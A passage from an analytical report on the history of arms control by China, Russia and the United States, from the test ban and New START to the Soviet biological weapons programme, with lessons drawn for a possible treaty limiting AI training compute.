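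In 1994 the two countries' positions "appeared irreconcilable", according to Evan Medeiros (2001), a specialist on Chinese foreign policy. China wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which it gave up in June 1996. It also fought over inspections, because it did not want American intelligence alone to be enough to send inspectors into Chinese sites. The final text lets states use evidence from their own satellites and sensors, but 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. The negotiators faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and this voting rule was their compromise.

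China has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until both ratify it, so the inspection system that China bargained over has never operated, and China's testing moratorium is backed only by its own promise.

The United States now says China has broken its promise not to test nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, according to NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'*. China's ambassador called the American remarks irresponsible. Explosions that small are hard to detect from a distance, particularly if they are muffled in a large cavity. If the charge is true, China gave up the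 tests that outsiders could easily detect but secretly carried out at least one that was harder to detect. Without inspections, China also has no easy way to disprove the charge if it is false.

### Why China signed

One simple inequality helps to separate the rival explanations. Let v be the military value that Chinese leaders saw in further tests, c the diplomatic cost of continuing them, and b the benefit of stopping other countries from testing. China signs when

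b + c > v.

The **self-interest** explanation is that China signed because v, the value of further testing, had fallen once it finished the warheads it most wanted. The timing fits, and so does Beijing's announcement, which presented the moratorium as following the completion of an effective force. But v had probably not fallen to zero, because China had run so few tests that its designers had more to learn from another series than American designers did.

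The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston attributes China's decision to sign the treaty largely to concern for its reputation. He points out that China accepted a real military constraint although nobody had paid it to sign or seriously threatened sanctions if it refused. Most of the world wanted the treaty, and Chinese leaders did not want to be blamed for wrecking it. On this account, governments value status among other states for its own sake, not just as a route to trade or aid.

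**Learning** would mean that leaders came to see limits on everyone as a source of security. During the 1980s and 1990s China developed a community of arms-control specialists, including diplomats and weapons scientists who regularly met foreign counterparts. They could explain to their superiors that a test ban would also hinder India and make new American designs harder to prove. In 1996 Johnston distinguished learning from adaptation, in which a government changes its tactics but keeps its basic beliefs, and he found more evidence of adaptation.

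Medeiros gives American diplomacy a larger role. According to *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his book, US policy played a significant and lasting part in China's gradual recognition that proliferation was dangerous. Washington combined incentives with sanctions, and its contacts with Chinese officials helped the specialist community to grow. Medeiros writes mainly about the spread of weapons and missile technology to other countries, and the ring magnets are a good example of pressure working in that area. It is less clear that the same pressure could have stopped a testing programme that Chinese leaders considered essential.

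Reputation alone does not seem to explain why China signed the test ban, because disapproval from abroad did not stop it from testing in 1994 and 1995. Japan froze most of its grant aid in 1995 in protest at the tests, and China went on testing. The same disapproval led to a signature only after China had finished its test series. Most likely, v fell first, and c then led Beijing to sign a permanent ban rather than keep a moratorium it was free to drop.

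The United States and China also kept cooperating on arms control during some bad years in their wider relationship. Medeiros describes American and Chinese officials meeting in Beijing to prepare for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2000 review conference while their regular talks on the subject were frozen. That conference was the first since 1985 to agree on a final document.

### Refusing three-way limits

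China signed the test ban but has not accepted limits on the number of its weapons. Since 2019 Washington has repeatedly asked it to join nuclear talks with Russia, and Beijing has replied that the larger arsenals must come down first. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said that the American arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's. He said China "would be happy to participate the next day" if Washington came down to the Chinese level, but added that this was not going to happen, according to TRT World's *China challenges US to reduce its nuclear arsenal to same level*.

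The gap has narrowed since then. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. SIPRI's totals for the same month, including retired warheads, were 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, as quoted in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026), so each had between eight and nine times as many as China. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has in its usable stockpile today. The figures for China are outside estimates, because it does not publish its numbers.

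Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though it has not filled all of them. China's Defence Ministry says that the country keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and does not take part in any arms race (China Military Online, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*, 2026). Because "minimum" does not specify a number of weapons, Beijing can keep using the word as the arsenal grows. In *The Bomb is Back* (2026), Tong Zhao calls Chinese nuclear restraint a myth that obscures the dangers of this expansion.

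New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. That day a Chinese diplomat in Washington said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage", according to TASS's *Unreasonable to ask China to join nuclear disarmament today*. Later that month the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the demand unfair, irrational and unworkable, according to Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). She rejected it again in October. The words "at this stage" allow for a later change of policy, but Beijing has not said publicly what reduction in the American and Russian arsenals, short of parity with its own, would be enough for it to join.

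President Trump told Fox News on 19 November 2026 that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That cut would leave about 3,000 American warheads, so if his second-hand account of a private conversation is accurate, the Chinese are asking for far less than Fu demanded. Trump said that even this cut would be hard for him.

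Later that day he met Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it contains no limits. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's own statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China still insists on them. The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, especially as Li had repeated the demand to the United Nations only a month before. Fu had also offered in 2020 to discuss nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the Security Council. In Shenzhen, China agreed to meet as a group of three instead of five, but it conceded nothing on the number of weapons.

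Inspections may be a bigger obstacle than warhead limits to China joining a treaty like New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Kristensen and Korda think that China has perhaps 34 deployed at most, because it stores nearly all its warheads away from their missiles. An equal cap would therefore let it deploy about 45 times as many as it does now. But inspections would require it to reveal where its weapons are, and a small force survives partly because an attacker cannot be sure of finding all of it. This explanation is an inference from the figures, since Beijing's public argument is about fairness. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests steps that would reveal much less. China could give notice of missile launches, or voluntarily stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which Lewis thinks it is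 unlikely to exceed anyway.

### When a limit became acceptable

China refused the 1963 test ban when it still needed to test in the atmosphere, and signed the 1996 ban once it had the warheads it most wanted. If it approaches AI the same way, Beijing would resist a cap on training compute that came before Chinese developers had the models its leaders thought they needed, even if it was willing to discuss the dangers. Just as the United States had more nuclear test data than China, American companies have more experimental results, and they could keep learning from these during a halt without any new large training runs.

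China has not always joined a treaty once it no longer needed what the treaty restricted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never threatened its arsenal, yet China stayed out until isolation became embarrassing. It still refuses a cap on deployed weapons, though one would hardly constrain it today. China does not always object to inspection, and it accepted international inspectors when it joined the chemical weapons ban in 1997. Its nuclear forces are different because secrecy is part of what protects them. Whether Chinese leaders come to see their largest computing clusters the same way would matter a great deal to any treaty that required them to declare the clusters' locations.

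## Nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow, 1972 to 2026

Moscow, unlike Beijing, was bound by nuclear limits for most of five decades. It agreed its first cap on long-range missiles with Washington in 1972, and the last one expired in February 2026. Soviet and Russian governments kept some of these limits for years, broke others and abandoned a few. Unlike Moscow's refusal of the Baruch Plan, this record gives some evidence of whether it would keep to a halt after agreeing to one.

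### From Kosygin's refusal to the treaties of 1972

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a ring of missiles around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. American officials feared that such anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences would drive a race in offensive missiles, because a country facing good defences needs more missiles to be sure some get through. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, added that extra offensive missiles cost less than the defences needed to stop them.

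President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to open talks on the subject when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension and that McNamara's argument about cost had shocked him, according to the American summary in Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. He would consider offence and defence together but wanted to discuss the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East first.

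Kosygin had good reason to insist on including offensive weapons, because the United States had many more intercontinental missiles in 1967. A limit on defences alone would have preserved that lead while stopping a Soviet defensive programme that was ahead of the American one. Washington accepted the wider agenda, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and in July 1968 Johnson announced an agreement to negotiate. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed the talks until November 1969.

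By then the Soviet Union was rapidly adding intercontinental missiles, especially very large ones, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. By 1970 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. The US Senate had also narrowly voted to continue Safeguard, an American missile-defence programme. In December 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty covering only missile defences, the idea Kosygin had earlier rejected. This time the Americans insisted on including offensive weapons.

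Some scholars think Soviet officials had come to accept McNamara's reasoning, partly through years of meetings between scientists from the two countries. A simpler explanation is that Moscow no longer needed to catch up in missiles and did not want to compete with American technology in missile defence. Both could be true, but the timing fits the second well.

On 26 May 1972, the two governments signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the ABM Treaty let each side defend two areas, later cut to one with 100 launchers. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years and prohibited new silos for intercontinental missiles, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. It let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers, compared with 1,054 for the United States, and have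 more launch tubes on submarines. The United States accepted these unequal numbers because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and more warheads. The two sides were only roughly equal, but neither was asking the other to stay clearly behind.

Under both agreements, each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and other national technical means, without on-site inspections. The Interim Agreement, in the text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), bars each party from interfering with the other's monitoring or deliberately concealing weapons from it. Washington had prepared by setting up a panel in July 1969 to judge which Soviet activities the United States could monitor, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII*.

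In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these agreements needed very little extra transparency. Silos take many months to dig and cannot move, so satellites could find and count them with or without a treaty. Thick concrete, rather than secrecy about their location, protected the missiles inside. Submarines rely on secrecy at sea, but satellites can count their launch tubes in the shipyard without revealing where the submarines will patrol. Counting launchers therefore gave the other side little information it could use in an attack.

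### The warheads that SALT I left out

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides could add more to the missiles it allowed.

The United States tested MIRVs successfully during the delay of 1968 and 1969, putting it five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to *SALT Treaties*. Each government then proposed a ban that suited its own stage of development. In April 1970 Washington proposed banning further tests and deployment, with on-site inspection. This would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a system the United States had already tested, and Moscow would not accept inspectors. The Soviet counter-proposal banned production and deployment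 but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet designers catch up while Washington had no way to check factories for hidden production.

Verification was also hard because satellite images could show a silo but not how many warheads its missile carried. Flight tests were easier to observe, so a ban on them would have been enforceable if it had come before either side finished testing.

MIRVs made the launcher cap much less useful. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker could destroy only 500 silos with its whole force. With three warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left. Both forces comply with the same launcher cap, but having three warheads per missile gives each government a reason to fire first in a crisis.

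The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Its strategic warheads rose from roughly 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 by 1990, while its number of launchers changed far less. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side of SALT, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

Later negotiators partly addressed the problem of missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, capped the number of these missiles. It counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads, even if a particular missile carried only one. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on condition that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and Russia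 abandoned START II the day after the withdrawal took effect.

A cap on training compute could leave a similar gap. Developers could get much more capable systems without breaking the cap by improving their training methods and by using more computing power when finished models run.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because an inland radar could more easily help guide a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

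Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Under an agreed statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a large radar's average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. A radar emitting 30,000 watts from a 100-square-metre antenna would just reach that limit. The limit did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space, so the two governments argued about the radar's purpose rather than its size, which the Americans could see.

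In 1987 Moscow let American congressmen visit the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Reagan administration said in 1988 that it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and Moscow dismantled it. Later Russian accounts suggest that the planners wanted to fill a gap in early warning and chose the inland site because building further north would have cost more.

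American monitoring found the radar, but Moscow did not admit the violation until six years later. The United States could wait because one unfinished radar did not give the Soviet Union a nationwide defence. A government that discovered a forbidden AI training run might have only months before the model was ready. It could also face the same argument about what a data centre was for.

### Inspectors under the INF Treaty

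The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington, but the treaty removed the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

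The treaty also allowed on-site inspections, which Moscow had resisted for decades. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, 20 a year at first and then 15 and 10, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and checked what left it, because the plant made a permitted intercontinental missile with a first stage much like that of the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

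Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, wanted to cut military spending and reduce tension with the West, and in 1986 he had already accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe. The treaty's design also made inspections easier to accept. Inspectors could visit listed sites but not search wherever they liked, and most of what they saw was due to be destroyed. Because the ban was total, a single banned missile found anywhere after the deadline would be a violation, so inspectors did not need to know how many missiles each side planned to use or where.

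Washington had at first asked for much more. In early 1987 it proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, which many American officials expected Moscow to reject. When Soviet negotiators showed that they might accept, American intelligence agencies and defence companies worried about Soviet inspectors visiting their own sites, and Washington narrowed its proposal. A country that leads in a technology may dislike intrusive inspection as much as one that is behind.

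### The missile that ended the treaty

INF inspections ended in 2001, but the treaty still barred Russia and the United States from having certain missiles. China had many missiles of this kind, and by 2007 President Vladimir Putin was complaining that countries near Russia had them.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials said Russia had first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher, they said. Either test might have looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range.

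Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister, but the display could not show the missile's range, and the United States did not attend. Moscow also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Its NATO allies endorsed the American finding, although Washington has not published most of the evidence behind it.

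Russia seems to have violated the treaty by using an exception in its rules and a missile that closely resembled a permitted one. American intelligence eventually detected the violation, but Russia had deployed the missile before the treaty collapsed.

### New START and the suspension of 2023

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two countries exchanged data, notified each other of changes, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and have its nose cone opened. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

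Both sides stopped inspections under New START in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States asked to resume them in 2022, but Russia refused, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, according to *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC). The treaty had no provision for suspension. Putin said he did so because Russia could not open its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases.

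The war in Ukraine made inspections seem more harmful to Moscow, even though the inspections had not changed. They probably would not have helped Ukraine much, because satellites already showed where the bases were. Refusing them also let Moscow punish Washington without spending money on new weapons.

In March 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. Moscow soon clarified that it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It also promised to keep New START's numerical limits. Washington stopped applying the treaty's verification rules in June but also promised to keep the limits.

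CISAC judges that satellites could probably still check the limits on launchers with fairly high confidence, but not the limit on warheads. In January 2025 the US government reported that Russia may have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads during 2024. Inspections had ended, so Washington could not confirm this and Russia had no agreed way to disprove it.

### Expiry, and what has happened since

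On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit", as Liang (2025) reported in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Konstantin Vorontsov (2025), a Russian Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations committee that the offer was meant to prevent an arms race. Putin did not offer to bring back inspections. *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts*, from the British defence institute RUSI, urged Washington to ask, before accepting the offer, why he was making it at that point.

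Russia likely wanted to extend the limits partly because the United States can add warheads quickly. Many American missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, and an extension would have stopped Washington from loading more while Russia spent heavily on the war in Ukraine. CISAC still thought a one-year extension was worth trying, because the United States could have added warheads later.

Trump never formally accepted the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. DiNanno, the State Department official, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when China's forces were growing and Russia had many short-range nuclear weapons outside the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The next day, when asked about a reported plan to observe the limits informally for six months, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an informal extension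 was hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

On 11 February 2026, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did (TASS, *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies*). A week earlier, his ministry had said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by them (The Moscow Times, *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits*, 2026). Putin's original offer covered only the year to February 2027.

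Some American strategists want to go above the old limits. *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026), from the Atlantic Council think tank, proposes a force able to deliver about 2,400 deployed warheads, some 55% more than New START allowed. The proposal is not US policy. In March 2026 the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. American land-based missiles had carried one warhead each for more than a decade, so the United States may be returning to multiple warheads on them, which SALT I did not limit.

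In September Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. The declaration from the Shenzhen summit of 19 November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the news agency Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with Washington alone or with both Washington and China.

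On 5 December Lavrov said that returning to the old agreements would hardly be useful, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. He cited France's plans to involve other European countries in its nuclear deterrent. He also argued that Moscow cannot ignore British and French weapons, because both countries are allied with the United States, whereas Russia has no military alliance with China.

An earlier Kommersant article puts France's arsenal at about 290 warheads and Britain's at 225. With America's 3,700 usable warheads, the total is 4,215, slightly fewer than Russia's 4,400. Russia's total includes a large stock of short-range weapons, so the comparison is worse for Moscow on long-range weapons alone. Still, Britain and France do not put Russia at an obvious disadvantage today, but Lavrov's point is partly about what they might do next.

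### Does Moscow keep limits for rank or because others can see?

One reading of this record is that Moscow keeps limits that preserve its status as Washington's equal. It accepted a launcher freeze after catching up in missiles, and it abandoned START II when the United States left the ABM Treaty. It has offered to keep New START's limits, which are the same for both countries although Russia's economy is far smaller. On this reading, Moscow demands that British and French weapons be counted in order to protect that status.

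The other reading is that Moscow keeps limits only while cheating is easy to see. It mostly stayed within caps on silos and submarines, which satellites could count. It seems to have broken the INF Treaty's missile ban after inspections ended, and it may have exceeded New START's warhead limit after refusing inspectors. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections.

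Most of the launcher limits were both equal and easy to monitor, so they fit both readings. START II is a better test. Satellites and inspectors could have checked compliance fairly well, but the treaty would have removed Russia's best land-based missiles while letting the United States keep multiple warheads on its submarines. Russia delayed for seven years and then dropped it, which suggests that good verification does not make an unfavourable bargain acceptable. Equality was not enough either, since the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, which applied equally to everyone. Krasnoyarsk fits neither reading, because the Soviet Union broke an equal limit by building a radar that satellites could easily see. Its planners may have expected to win the argument about the radar's purpose.

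How a limit affects Moscow's rank seems to better explain whether it accepts the limit, while how easily others can see a violation seems to better explain whether it complies. If the same is true of AI, Russia would be reluctant to sign a cap that froze it well behind the United States and China unless it got something in return, perhaps a formal say in running the agreement. After signing, it would be more likely to comply with a limit on large data centres than with one on what engineers do inside them. Both predictions are inferences from nuclear arms control, where Moscow had an arsenal to trade.

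## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Russia and China both belong to two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, has inspectors who can enter private factories as well as military bases. Because each treaty applies the same ban to every member, comparing them comes close to a controlled test of the effect of inspections.

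### Why the biological ban had no inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to make weapons from bacteria and viruses. He gave up toxins separately in February 1970, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final text with Washington. According to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft had banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

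Neither Moscow nor Washington much wanted inspectors. Moscow was still refusing them for nuclear weapons, and Washington had already given up its biological weapons, so it had little to bargain with. Inspections would also have been difficult, because the same tanks can grow anthrax for a weapon or a vaccine, and a few living cells can become a large stock within days. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans germs and toxins by purpose, allowing only types and quantities justified by peaceful or protective work. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

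Nixon's officials had a selfish reason to want the ban. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told PBS's *Plague War* that papers sent to the president warned that America was already protected by its nuclear weapons and was pioneering a weapon that many other states could use to destroy it. A cheap weapon of mass destruction threatens the strongest country most, and the same reasoning could make such a weapon attractive to a country that feels behind.

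### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a large expansion of this work. Scientists would use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs that resisted antibiotics and evaded vaccines. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1974 and presented as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

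Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and three ministries. Seven or eight plants could have made thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the programme had fully tested 13 combinations of agent and delivery system, but its stockpiles still held only ordinary strains. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles, so the weapons could have reached Europe but hardly any of the United States.

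### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence blamed an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology centre in the city. According to the National Security Archive, Meselson was among the scientists who doubted the American account, and others noted that even a leak might have come from defensive work.

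Meselson kept asking to visit, and a team finally reached the city in June 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team worked without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used an official list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate families, and interviewed survivors, relatives and friends about 52 patients. They also read gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. From these sources they identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

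The team then mapped where patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. It had both home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 (the match with the number of deaths is a coincidence). It placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19, which began on Monday 2 April. Between the start of those classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. For the rest of April, it blew that way in fewer than 2% of readings.

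Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release using a model of how a cloud spreads and data from infected monkeys. About 2% of the workers in a pipe workshop 2.8 km downwind had caught anthrax. If 8,000 inhaled spores kill half the people exposed, the curve fitted to the monkey data implies that nine spores kill 2%. A release of about four billion spores would have delivered that dose at the workshop. A different set of monkey data implied a release 150 times larger. By weight, the estimates range from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

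The study showed that the spores came through the air from Compound 19, but it could not show what the staff had been doing there, so it did not by itself prove a breach of the treaty. A more recent paper, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, describes the site as an anthrax production plant where someone removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it. American officials had suspected a leak from such a plant since 1980, but they had no right to inspect the site, so for twelve years they could only argue about it.

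### Why Soviet leaders cheated

The documents that would explain the decision remain secret. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with scientists who lacked the clearance to know what the leadership was thinking, and infers much of the rest from how Soviet military decisions were usually made.

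In his account, people inside the Soviet system advocated the expansion before it had a military purpose. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw Soviet biology falling far behind the West and concluded that only a weapons programme would bring in the money to catch up. Colleagues credited him with saying that the party would refuse to fund ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed to justify it to colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. The General Staff tended to copy any new Western technology, and could imagine using germs against the survivors of a nuclear war or against China's much larger population. A real civilian biotechnology industry offered cover, and discovery seemed unlikely.

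Soviet officials also told one another that the Americans were cheating. The KGB told weapons scientists that the United States still had an offensive programme, and Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had merely moved it into companies and universities. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories, which were being turned into cancer research centres, and complained that his visit was superficial.

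The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this suspicion. They had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing belief. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their book.

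How much that belief mattered is uncertain. In a fuller text of his essay, also called *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Politburo staff and programme managers that the deception did not affect the decision. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, says he came to think that the most senior officials must have known the truth, because Soviet intelligence never found any real evidence of an American programme. The story of American cheating probably did more to reassure the scientists than to persuade the Politburo.

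### Admission, and the protocol of 2001

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Kremlin papers collected in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how hard it had become for Soviet officials to stop lying about it. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. The foreign minister, Shevardnadze, had admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar in October 1989, but in August 1990 he told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

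Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before May 1990, and says a memo sent to him that month left out so much that officials were lying to their own president. Gorbachev could therefore have promised to end the programme without being able to find out whether his generals had done so.

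Boris Yeltsin had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in 1992, as president of Russia, he acknowledged that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused it. He also admitted that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty. That September, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times saw no need to reciprocate, because only Russia had "a 20-year Soviet violation" to deal with. Russian negotiators argued about the terms of access from 1993 until the effort ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, and the military institutes have stayed closed to outsiders.

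These revelations led governments to try to add inspections to the convention. Negotiations began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Members would have declared their biodefence and some other laboratories, received occasional visits, and accepted investigations when another member made an accusation. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits to protect those secrets, since a single microbe sample can reveal years of research.

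Russia and China have blamed the United States for the lack of inspections ever since it ended the talks. But during the talks, Russia had pressed for lists of agents with threshold quantities, which other governments feared would make small stocks look legal, and China had wanted few visits and an end to Western export controls. In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention, alleging American weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

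### How the chemical ban works

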